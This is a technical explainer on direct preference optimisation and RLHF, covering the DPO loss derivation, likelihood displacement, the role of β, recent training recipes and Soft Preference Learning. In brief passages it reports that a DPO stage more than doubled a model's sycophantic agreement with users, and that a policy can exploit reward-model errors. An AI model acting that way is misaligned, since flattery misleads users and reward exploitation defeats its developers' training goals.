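# Why direct preference optimisation can suppress high-reward responses and destabilise training, and when an explicit reward model helps

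## Preference data, reward models and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on human judgements about which of two responses is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, presented it as a simpler alternative to the usual method at the time, in which developers first fitted a separate model to score responses and then trained the language model to produce high-scoring ones. DPO aims at the same result with a single loss function and no separate scorer. The method spread quickly. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or one of its variants.

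Critics have since argued that DPO can lower the probability of responses that people would rate highly, that its training can become unstable, and that a separate reward model works better in some settings. These criticisms concern specific terms in the formulas, so this section starts with the formulas, most of which predate DPO.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a probability for each. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole response, so the model defines a distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called a policy. Preference training usually starts from a model already trained on a large body of text and then on examples of good answers. This starting model is the reference policy, or prior, π_ref.

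Each example in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, two responses to it (ideally sampled from the reference policy) and a label for the one that a person preferred. The winner is usually written y_w and the loser y_l. Comparisons are more practical than numerical scores. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early application of the two-stage method to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people had trouble giving consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

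Preference labels are noisy. When Ziegler and his colleagues picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for random guessing. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that raters disagree on 37 per cent of comparisons in the dialogue dataset that Anthropic released in 2022, which many DPO experiments use. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to account for this disagreement, which is to treat each label as a random draw, with some probability that a member of the rater population prefers y₁ to y₂.

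The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, is the usual assumption about that probability. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward r(x,y), and makes the outcome of a comparison depend only on the gap between two scores:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. The higher-reward response is preferred 73 per cent of the time when the rewards differ by 1, and 88 per cent when they differ by 2. The model cannot represent circular preferences, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C and C tends to beat A. It also leaves the rewards partly undetermined, because adding the same constant to every reward for a given prompt changes no prediction. The derivation of DPO relies on this freedom to shift the rewards.

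### The two-stage method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins by estimating the hidden rewards. Developers typically take a copy of the fine-tuned language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and train this reward model to minimise

−log σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) )

on average over the labelled pairs. The loss is small when the winner outscores the loser by a wide margin. A trained network is not the only possible source of rewards. As *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) points out, a program can also compute them. In both cases the reward is explicit: there is a score r(x,y) that exists apart from the policy.

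The next stage trains the policy to maximise

E[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average E runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is the average, again over the policy's own responses, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). It equals zero when the two distributions coincide, and it becomes large when the policy often produces text that was improbable under the reference. In most implementations, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the reward arrives once, at the end of the response, while the penalty accrues token by token.

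The reward model was trained on samples from the reference policy (or something close to it), so its scores become unreliable on very different text. Without the KL penalty, a policy may exploit these errors to maximise its score. The penalty also preserves some variety in the outputs. Ziegler and his co-authors also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style, for example how cheerful a continuation was.

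The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, and Slocum and colleagues give 0.01 to 0.1 as the typical range for both RLHF and DPO. These values can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling both β and every reward does not change the best policy.

The standard algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski et al., 2017). PPO alternates between sampling responses from the current policy and making several optimisation passes over them to raise the probability of those that scored better than expected. To prevent destructively large steps, it clips the ratio of new to old probabilities, so moving the ratio outside a narrow band around one, such as 0.8 to 1.2,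 does not improve the objective.

### From the objective to the DPO loss

The second-stage objective has an exact solution. Fix a prompt x and write out the KL divergence. The policy then has to maximise the average, over its own responses, of

r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation of the average of

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β.

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the other logarithm, where it multiplies π_ref. The product π_ref exp(r/β) is positive but does not in general sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ), makes it a proper distribution:

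π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x).

In terms of π_opt, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). The term log Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when its two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best policy is π_opt itself. Its probabilities are those of the reference policy, each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. An extra unit of reward multiplies this factor by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

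The result requires β to be positive and π_ref to give every response nonzero probability. It also assumes the policy can be any distribution, whereas a real network can represent only some distributions and training may stop before reaching the best of them. Ziegler and his co-authors gave the same optimum in 2019 and estimated its reward by sampling. Their PPO runs were still well below that reward after two million continuations, though longer training closed most of the gap.

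Nobody can compute π_opt directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. The continuations in that 2019 work were only 24 tokens long, from a vocabulary of 50,257, which already makes more than 10^112 of them. Rafailov and colleagues got round the sum by solving the formula for the reward instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

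The unknown Z(x) is still there, but it depends on the prompt alone. It is one of those constants that the Bradley-Terry model ignores. Two responses to the same prompt share the same β log Z(x), and it drops out when one reward is subtracted from the other:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ( β log( π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

The right-hand side now contains two policies and no reward model. Put the policy in training, π, in the place of π_opt, ask for the policy that makes the observed labels most probable, and the result is the DPO loss, an average over the labelled pairs of

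−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss from the first stage of RLHF, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward model's score. This quantity is the implicit reward, and the margin is the preferred response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's. Gradient descent on the loss widens the margin, but pushes less strongly as the margin grows.

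### One pair in numbers

Suppose both responses are about thirty tokens long, and the reference policy gives the winner a log-probability of −42 and the loser −40. These are ordinary figures, since thirty tokens with an average probability of a quarter each come to roughly −42. Before training, the policy and the reference are the same model, so both log-ratios and the margin are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693.

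After some training at β = 0.1, the policy gives the winner −41 and the loser −44:

| | Reference log-probability | Policy log-probability | Log-ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner | −42 | −41 | +1 | +0.1 |
| Loser | −40 | −44 | −4 | −0.4 |

The margin is 0.5. Since σ(0.5) is 0.62, the implicit reward now implies that 62 per cent of raters would choose the winner, and the loss has fallen to 0.474. The loser was about seven times more probable than the winner under the reference, and now the winner is twenty times more probable than the loser. With β at 0.1, a prediction of 62 per cent requires the odds to shift by a factor of nearly 150.

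### Two temperatures

In the formula for π_opt, β divides the reward inside the exponential, as temperature divides energy in statistical physics. A low β concentrates probability on the highest-scoring responses, while a high β keeps the distribution close to the reference policy. This temperature of the target distribution, τ, applies to whole responses. In standard RLHF and DPO, τ equals β, which also sets the weight of the prior. Slocum and colleagues split the KL term into two parts to set the temperature and the prior's weight separately.

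Users of language models will know a different temperature, the decoding temperature, which applies when a finished model generates text. For each token in turn, the software divides the model's raw scores by T and renormalises them. Rafailov and colleagues compare DPO with PPO at decoding temperatures between 0 and 1.

Rescaling token probabilities one at a time can give a different distribution over responses from rescaling the probabilities of whole responses. In *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023) give the example of a model that chooses between "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door", each with probability 0.3, and gives irrelevant answers the remaining 0.1. Lowering the temperature of whole responses keeps the three sensible answers equally likely. Lowering it token by token favours the two "tap" answers, because their shared first word has a probability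 of 0.6. If the irrelevant answers count as a single one-word response, then at T = 0.5 token-by-token scaling gives the two "tap" answers about 39 per cent each and "close door" about 20 per cent, while whole-response scaling gives each of the three about 32 per cent.

Software applies the temperature token by token because the exact calculation would need another intractable sum over all responses. This approximation can even reverse the temperature's effect. In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) construct a two-token model in which raising the decoding temperature makes the output less varied over some range. So raising a trained model's decoding temperature does not, in general, reproduce a policy trained towards a higher τ.

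### What "suppression" can mean

The complaint that DPO suppresses high-reward responses can refer to three separate events, and they have different causes.

A good response may stay improbable because it had little probability under the reference policy, π_ref. Suppose a response earns one unit of reward more than a rival but is 100,000 times less probable under π_ref. At β = 0.1, the extra reward multiplies its odds against the rival by about 22,000, so it is still four or five times less probable than the rival. This happens at the exact optimum, which is the same for DPO and for RLHF with the same β.

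Driving a loser's probability to zero is a problem when the loser is nearly as good as the winner. If raters would split 55 to 45 over two answers, the Bradley-Terry gap between them is only 0.2, and at β = 0.1 the optimum shifts the odds against the weaker answer by a factor of about seven. But a single label for that pair still marks one answer as the winner and the other as the loser, and DPO can keep lowering the loser's probability far below that optimum.

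DPO can also make the preferred response less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement. If training had instead taken the log-probability of the preferred response in the pair above from −42 to −45, and that of the rejected response from −40 to −48, the log-ratios would be −3 and −8. The margin would still be 0.5 and the loss 0.474, but the preferred response would be twenty times less probable than before training. Lambert describes this pattern, in which both responses become less probable and the rejected one falls further, as one of DPO's core issues. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair, and the loss for that pair does not determine which ones.

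## The case for DPO: the same optimum with one training stage

Rafailov and colleagues proved that a policy's log-ratios can express every pattern of preferences that a separate Bradley-Terry reward model can, so in principle DPO loses nothing by leaving the reward model out. Leaving it out also saves memory and computing time. Some later theory supports the concentrated policies that critics object to, at least where a user wants one good answer.

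### The equivalence result

DPO searches over policies, while the first stage of RLHF searches over reward functions. By the theorem, every reward function has a matching policy, so DPO's search space is no smaller.

Two reward functions are equivalent when the difference between them depends only on the prompt, because such a difference does not change the preference probabilities in the Bradley-Terry model. Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy, since adding a constant to every reward for a prompt multiplies π_ref exp(r/β) and its sum Z(x) by the same factor. If β is positive and π_ref gives every response nonzero probability, each group of equivalent rewards contains exactly one of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. Subtracting β log Z(x) from any reward in the group gives this reward. It is unique because if two policies had implicit rewards that differed by f(x),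 then π′(y|x) would equal π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β), and since both policies sum to one, f(x) must be zero. In effect, DPO fixes the free constant for each prompt so that the probabilities sum to one.

The match also holds on finite datasets. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, shows that for any list of labelled pairs, the DPO loss of a policy equals the reward-model loss of the reward that induces it. DPO therefore gives the same policy as fitting a reward model and then solving for the optimal policy, provided that the candidate policies are exactly those induced by the candidate rewards and both methods reach the minimum of their loss. Kang does not extend the claim to approximate training, which is the only kind possible with a large network.

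Recovering the policy that is best for the raters' true preferences requires further conditions. The labels must follow the Bradley-Terry model, and there must be enough of them to estimate the preference probabilities. Anthropic's dialogue dataset has only one comparison per prompt, and for a single comparison taken alone, the loss favours an unlimited margin between the two responses. The pairs must also cover the responses the policy might produce, because the loss does not directly constrain a response that appears in no pair. When Rafailov and colleagues lacked the model that had generated a dataset, they fine-tuned their reference policy on the preferred responses to bring it closer to the data. Finally, the network must be able to represent the optimal policy.

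A reward model trained on the same pairs also depends on the Bradley-Terry assumption, the number of labels and their coverage, so these limits are not specific to DPO. But RLHF then samples new responses and scores them with the reward model, so its predictions for responses the pairs don't cover can improve or worsen the policy.

### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks, with models of up to six billion parameters. The first task tested optimisation alone, because they knew the true reward. GPT-2-large continued the first few words of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the result was. For each of 25,000 openings, they sampled four continuations and formed all six pairs. They then trained policies by several methods, varying the strength of regularisation, and plotted average reward against KL divergence from the reference.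 DPO earned the highest reward at every level of divergence. It beat a version of PPO that received the classifier's true scores, so PPO was optimising the same objective less well, and errors in a learned reward model cannot explain the whole gap.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts with GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the model's summary won. At a decoding temperature of 0, DPO won about 61 per cent and PPO 57 per cent, PPO's best result at any temperature. As the temperature rose towards 1, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the original GPT-J, while DPO's fell much less.

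Human raters saw the same pattern. They preferred DPO's summaries (at temperature 0.25) to PPO's (at 0) 58 per cent of the time. When both summaries came from PPO, they preferred the one sampled at temperature 1 only 17 per cent of the time. The effect of temperature matters because the RLHF objective averages over responses sampled from the policy at temperature 1. A policy that produces good summaries only at temperature 0 still assigns a lot of probability to poor ones.

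The same two policies then summarised news articles, which neither had seen in preference training. Compared with the reference summaries, DPO won 36 per cent of the time at temperature 0 and 31 per cent at 0.25, while PPO won 26 and 23 per cent.

On the third task, single-turn dialogue, DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the preferred responses in Anthropic's dataset. It did about as well as best-of-128 sampling, which generates 128 responses and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a publicly available PPO model but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base model, so they used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO.

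GPT-4's judgments seem reliable enough for these purposes, since it agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with one another. The quality of the PPO baselines is more doubtful, and Lambert concludes from later comparisons that reinforcement learning performs slightly better than DPO.

### Cheaper and steadier training

A PPO run typically uses four networks: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value network that predicts future reward. It also has to generate text between updates. DPO needs only the policy and the reference, and Lambert points out that developers can halve peak memory by computing the reference's log-probabilities once, before training. The loss takes a few lines of code and runs on the software developers already use for ordinary fine-tuning. *GAW-PO* (2026) reports roughly 40 GPU-hours for one full run on a model with seven billion parameters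 and about 209,000 pairs.

The DPO loss also avoids a source of noise in reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods adjust the probability of each sampled response in proportion to its score, and these updates vary widely unless the method subtracts a typical score for that prompt. PPO estimates this typical score with a value network, which is hard to train. DPO doesn't need this estimate because the prompt's constant cancels within each pair of responses.

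The gradient for one pair is

−β σ( r̂(x,y_l) − r̂(x,y_w) ) [ ∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x) ],

where r̂ is the implicit reward. The σ term, which weakens the push as the margin grows, is 0.5 at the start of training, 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 and below 0.01 at a margin of 5. Rafailov and colleagues found that this weight matters: without it, a model trained to raise winners and lower losers could end up repeating a single word.

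Lambert recalls that developers took several months to find suitable settings for DPO, in particular surprisingly low learning rates. Since then, its main attraction has been that a team can quickly change the dataset, rerun the training and compare the results. In Lambert's view, the data and the starting model matter far more than the choice of algorithm.

### Use in current training recipes

Most recent open recipes combine DPO with reinforcement learning. *WildTrace* (2026) describes the typical sequence as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning stage now often uses verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking a mathematical answer or running code. DPO covers qualities that a program cannot easily check, such as helpfulness.

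| Model | Year | Stages after pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think and Instruct | 2025 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| Index SLM | 2026 | SFT, DPO |
| Instella-MoE | 2026 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning, distillation |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning, online DPO, alignment with a published charter |
| Apertus 1.5 70B | 2026 | SFT, reinforcement learning, offline DPO, online DPO |

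*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports gains at every stage, and larger gains from reinforcement learning after DPO than straight after SFT. Its preference data differ considerably from the human comparisons of 2023. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs label a large model's response as the winner and a very small model's as the loser, and a GPT model judged another 125,000. The interpretation of Bradley-Terry as describing a population of raters fits such data only loosely. The same paper reports that the DPO stage more than doubled the rate of sycophantic agreement, in which a model sides with the user's stated view, and that the large-against-small pairs contributed more to this than the judged ones.

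*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) places DPO after reinforcement learning. DPO raised the average score on the development benchmarks from 49.3 to 54.8 per cent for the smaller model and from 55.3 to 61.2 per cent for the larger. Much of this training was online DPO, in which the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a judge model picks the best and the worst, and the policy is trained on that pair with the DPO loss. Online DPO therefore has to sample responses during training, which offline DPO avoids. The larger model's online run used 144 computing nodes for just under half a day, 16 of them for the judge.

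DPO can fail for reasons unrelated to its loss. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) found that DPO at first made their model less accurate. Instella-MoE sends each token to a few of its 64 specialised subnetworks, called experts, and a balancing mechanism left over from pretraining kept changing these assignments. Turning the mechanism off cut the share of tokens whose top expert changed from 54 to 5 per cent, and DPO then improved the responses without harming reasoning. The same recipe had not reduced accuracy in a model without experts.

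Not every open recipe includes DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning against an open reward model, so that the reward acts on the policy's own responses. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a recipe that ends with DPO. Proprietary developers mostly keep their methods private, so these examples are weak evidence of how the strongest models are trained.

### When a concentrated policy is the goal

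For many uses, developers want a policy that concentrates probability on a few responses, although critics fault DPO for producing one. Someone who asks for a bug fix receives one answer, so any probability the policy keeps on worse answers lowers the expected quality. The KL-regularised optimum keeps some probability on those answers because the objective penalises moving away from the reference policy.

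Kang's result concerns how quickly preference training identifies the best response, leaving aside the rest of the distribution. For each prompt, let y_fit be the response with the highest fitted reward and y_best the one with the highest true reward r*, both among the responses that the reference policy can produce. The temperature-zero regret is the average over prompts of

r*(x, y_best) − r*(x, y_fit).

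Temperature here means τ, not the decoding temperature. As τ goes to zero, β does too, and π_opt puts all its probability on the highest-reward response.

In Kang's online setting, each round draws a prompt, samples two responses from the current policy, obtains a preference label and refits the reward to all the labels so far. The next policy is the optimum for that reward, still relative to the original π_ref. Kang proves that the expected total regret stays below a constant, regardless of the number of rounds. Because the two losses are equal, the bound also covers online DPO. An earlier bound on total regret, for the whole distribution, grew with the logarithm of the number of rounds. With a fixed dataset sampled from π_ref, the expected temperature-zero regret falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, so each tenfold reduction needs the same number of extra comparisons.

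In the proof, Kang assumes that the best response to each prompt beats every alternative by at least some fixed amount of reward. A fitted reward then has either zero regret or regret above a fixed minimum. One with nonzero regret also fits the preference data worse than the true reward does, by a fixed amount in expectation. The chance of selecting such a reward therefore shrinks exponentially as labels accumulate, and its sum over infinitely many rounds is finite.

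Besides the gap, Kang assumes that:

- the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward is among the candidates;
- the candidates form a compact set (roughly, a finite number of them can approximate all the rest) and vary continuously across responses;
- training finds the exact minimum of the loss in every round.

The gap must hold for every candidate reward, not only the true one, which is hard to reconcile with language, where many wordings are equally good. Kang replies that users could not tell near-ties apart anyway. That is a fair point in practice, since choosing the second of two near-equal answers makes almost no difference, but the proof does not cover near-ties. Even in Kang's simulation, with only six possible responses, the program had to try 47 random problems before it found one with a gap of at least 0.2 across all 20,000 prompts.

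The fixed number in the online bound can also be enormous. It grows at least as fast as e^(8B/β), where B is the largest absolute reward, because the policy may sample some responses very rarely at low β. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor exceeds 10^34. This is a worst case, and regret in Kang's simulation was close to zero before round 100. But the simulation used β between 1/3 and 1, well above the usual range for language models.

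Even when every assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the response that the fitted reward ranks first, which may not be the one the policy usually generates. DPO's implicit reward ranks responses by log(π/π_ref), so a response can rank first and still be improbable. In the earlier example, the better response is 100,000 times less probable than its rival under the reference. It wins at temperature zero, but the optimal policy at β = 0.1 still produces the rival more often. Developers could sample many responses and keep the one with the highest log-ratio, but every answer would then take more compute. They could also lower β to sharpen the output, but that would also weaken the constraint that keeps the policy close to the reference.

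## How one parameter sets both the pull of the prior and the spread of outputs

Because β is both the temperature of the target distribution and the weight of the prior, lowering it concentrates the output and weakens the prior. A team might want to change only one of these, for example to reduce the influence of a flawed reference policy while keeping answers varied.

### Splitting the penalty in two

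The KL penalty is the difference between a cross-entropy and an entropy:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

The entropy H(π) is the average of −log π(y|x) over the policy's own responses, and it is high when the policy spreads its probability widely. The cross-entropy H(π, π_ref) is the average of −log π_ref(y|x) over the same responses, and it is high when the policy produces text that was improbable under the reference. Subtracting β times the KL divergence therefore favours variety and discourages departures from the prior, with equal weight on each. Giving the entropy its own weight τ and the cross-entropy its own weight λ changes the RLHF objective to

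E[ r(x,y) ] + τ H(π) − λ H(π, π_ref).

For a fixed prompt, the policy has to maximise the average, over its own responses, of r + λ log π_ref − τ log π. Dividing by −τ and gathering the reward and the prior into one logarithm, as in the derivation of π_opt, gives the best policy:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(λ/τ) exp( r(x,y)/τ ),

where ∝ means "proportional to". The derivation needs a positive τ, but λ can be zero, in which case the prior drops out. Setting τ = λ = β makes the exponent on the prior equal to 1 and recovers the optimum of DPO. Standard RLHF has the same optimum and so the same tie, which means that training an explicit reward model does not by itself separate the two settings.

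Taking logarithms shows what each setting does:

log π(y|x) = ( r(x,y) + λ log π_ref(y|x) ) / τ + a constant for the prompt.

The bracketed expression is a score that combines the reward with the prior. λ determines how this score ranks the responses, and τ determines how strongly the policy favours higher-scoring responses.

With an explicit reward, a developer can separate the pull of the prior from the spread of outputs by changing the reward alone. Adding (λ − τ) log π_ref to the reward and using τ as the ordinary KL coefficient gives the two-parameter optimum. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) proves an equivalent result and applies it without training. Its method samples several candidates from the reference policy and picks one at random, with probabilities that depend on the adjusted reward. The approximation error shrinks in inverse proportion to the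 number of candidates.

Wang and his co-authors also give a reason to adjust the prior's weight. In a simplified model with two possible answers, the prior and the reward both give noisy evidence about which is correct. If their errors are independent and Gaussian, the most accurate rule weights each source by its average evidence for the correct answer divided by the variance of that evidence. The reliability of the prior relative to the reward should therefore set λ, and would also fix the spread of outputs when one parameter controls both.

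### Three responses in numbers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. A is common under the prior but worthless, B is good and fairly common, and C is slightly better than B but rare.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Reward | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
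| Optimum at β = 0.01 | below 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Optimum at τ = 0.5, λ = 0 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.51 |

At β = 1, the policy still gives the worthless response, A, more than a third of the time, and the best response, C, is the least likely. Lowering β to 0.1 nearly eliminates A, but B remains more likely than C because the prior favours B over C by three to one, and C's extra 0.1 of reward multiplies its odds against B by only 2.7. C overtakes B once β falls below about 0.091, and by β = 0.01 it has nearly all the probability. No value of β makes C the most likely response while leaving A more than a trace of probability.

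If the pull of the prior (λ) and the spread of outputs (τ) are set separately, the policy can rank responses by reward and still keep its outputs varied. With τ = 0.5 and λ = 0, it ranks them by reward and gives response B a probability of 42 per cent. The row for β = 0.5 has the same τ, so the two rows differ only because of the prior.

Removing the prior completely is safe here only because there are just three responses. A language model can produce a vast number of strings, and the prior makes fluent text more probable than gibberish with a similar reward, so in practice λ has to stay above zero.

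The tie also matters when rewards are equal, as verifiable rewards often are for correct answers. Suppose two correct solutions earn the same reward and one is 99 times more probable under the prior. The odds stay at 99 to 1 for every β, but with λ at half of τ, they fall to about 10 to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that the usual objective tends to specify a policy with one dominant kind of answer, so even a perfect optimiser would produce such a policy.

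Adding entropy only partly solves the problem. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that even with entropy regularisation, small differences in reward become exponential differences in probability when regularisation is weak. In the two-parameter formula, the spread widens only if τ is large enough relative to the gaps between rewards. The remedy GX-Chen and colleagues propose is to raise the rewards of good responses that are rare under the prior, which requires an explicit reward.

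### How small majorities become near-certainties

Slocum and colleagues apply the formula to raters who disagree. Suppose a share p of them prefers answer y to answer y′. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

p = exp(r(y)) / ( exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′)) ),

so exp(r) is proportional to each answer's share of the support. Substituting this into the optimum of DPO or RLHF gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) p^(1/β).

At β = 0.1 the policy raises the raters' odds to the tenth power, and at β = 0.01 to the hundredth. If 80 per cent of raters prefer y and the prior is neutral, then at β = 0.1 odds of 4 to 1 become 4^10 to 1, or about a million to one, and the policy gives y 99.9999 per cent of the time.

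The result extends to more than two answers if p is the share of people who like an answer best. Slocum and his co-authors imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which 55 per cent choose a higher minimum wage and the other three options get 20, 15 and 10 per cent. With a neutral prior and β = 0.1, the optimal policy would recommend a higher minimum wage about 99.996 per cent of the time.

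Setting β to 1 would stop this amplification, but the policy would then match the raters only if the prior were neutral. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes how, at β = 1, the policy gives too little probability to whichever answer the reference policy makes less likely. If the prior is 10 to 1 against the answer that 80 per cent of raters prefer, the policy gives that answer only 29 per cent of the time. With τ = 1 and λ = 0.1, the figure is 76 per cent.

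These are properties of the optimum, but a trained model may lack variety for other reasons. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) measures concentration by the chance that two samples from a model are the same. It splits the excess concentration relative to human responses into a part due to the objective and a part due to limited data, limited capacity and imperfect optimisation. Whether the objective's part is positive depends on the reward, the reference and the human distribution. Slocum and colleagues' calculation therefore shows that the objective can cause a collapse, but not how much of the uniformity in real DPO models is due to the objective.

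### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues call the two-parameter objective Soft Preference Learning (SPL). It has a DPO-style loss, which they derive by solving the new optimum for the reward:

r(x,y) = τ log π(y|x) − λ log π_ref(y|x) + τ log Z(x).

The last term again depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. The loss for one labelled pair is

−log σ( τ log( π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x) ) − λ log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

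SPL therefore needs no explicit reward, and a developer can implement it by changing one coefficient in existing DPO code. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2024) separately published the same loss as H-DPO in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*.

In the first section's pair of thirty-token responses, the reference gave the winner a log-probability of −42 and the loser −40. At β = 0.1, the policy had to make the winner 20 times more probable than the loser to reach a predicted preference of 62 per cent. With τ = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, it has to make the winner only 4.5 times more probable. The margin also starts at (τ − λ) times the reference's log-ratio, here −0.2, instead of zero, because flattening the prior changes the target before any label has an effect.

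Energy rank alignment, the method of *Aligning Transformers with Continuous Feedback via Energy Rank Alignment* (2024), also has separate parameters for entropy and the prior. The EXPO losses of Hu and colleagues are based on interpolation criteria that address the same collapse at low β. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) instead maximises entropy subject to a minimum level of quality.

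Developers can also apply SPL through reinforcement learning by adding an entropy bonus to the reward, though this may be harder to control. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) reports that entropy terms often make training unstable when reinforcement learning is used on language models, and lower the reward as entropy rises. Slocum and colleagues note that the usual entropy bonuses are orders of magnitude smaller than the ones they consider.

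### Tempering whole responses

The SPL optimum is a tempered version of the DPO optimum. Since

π_ref^(λ/τ) exp(r/τ) = ( π_ref exp(r/λ) )^(λ/τ),

SPL takes the policy that DPO would reach at β = λ, raises the probability of each complete response to the power λ/τ, and normalises once over all responses. The ratio τ/λ acts as a temperature on whole responses. A ratio of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and a higher ratio flattens the distribution. Mattei and Loureiro prove that, among distributions with the required entropy, tempering the original as a whole gives the one closest to it in KL divergence. Tempering this way also keeps responses in the same order of probability.

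Decoding temperature lacks this guarantee. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, explain the difference by comparing how the two methods weight the next token. Tempering whole responses raises the probability of each possible completion to a power and then adds the results, whereas tempering tokens adds the probabilities first and then raises the sum to the power.

Suppose a model starts with "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" 40 per cent. After "yes" it produces one of two endings, the first 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent. After "no" it always produces the same ending.

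| Response | Original | Whole-response temperature 1.4 | Token temperature 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes", common ending | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| "Yes", rare ending | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| "No" | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

Token-level tempering makes "no" the most probable response, which it was not before, because the "yes" responses pass through two uncertain choices and the temperature flattens the probabilities at both.

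Exact whole-response sampling is intractable, so Karan and Du proposed an approximation for the opposite case, sharpening. Their method repeatedly regenerates parts of a response and accepts or rejects the changes. It nearly matched reinforcement learning on several reasoning benchmarks and beat it on some. But *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that such samplers do not accurately reproduce the intended distribution with realistic amounts of computation. SPL builds the temperature into training, so generating a response takes no more computation than usual. Shih and colleagues had already fine-tuned models to do this for a range of temperatures, though without preference data.

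Slocum and colleagues attribute part of SPL's advantage over decoding temperature to the fact that it preserves the order of responses. That cannot fully explain why SPL's output stays coherent. Tempering whole responses would be identical to tempering each token if a token's probabilities did not depend on the earlier tokens. Because they do, tempering whole responses gives extra weight to openings with many uncertain continuations, which may well include garbled openings. More likely, the output stays coherent because preference pairs seldom contain garbled text, so training on them does little to raise its probability. If so, the trained model stays coherent partly because it has not reached the exact optimum.

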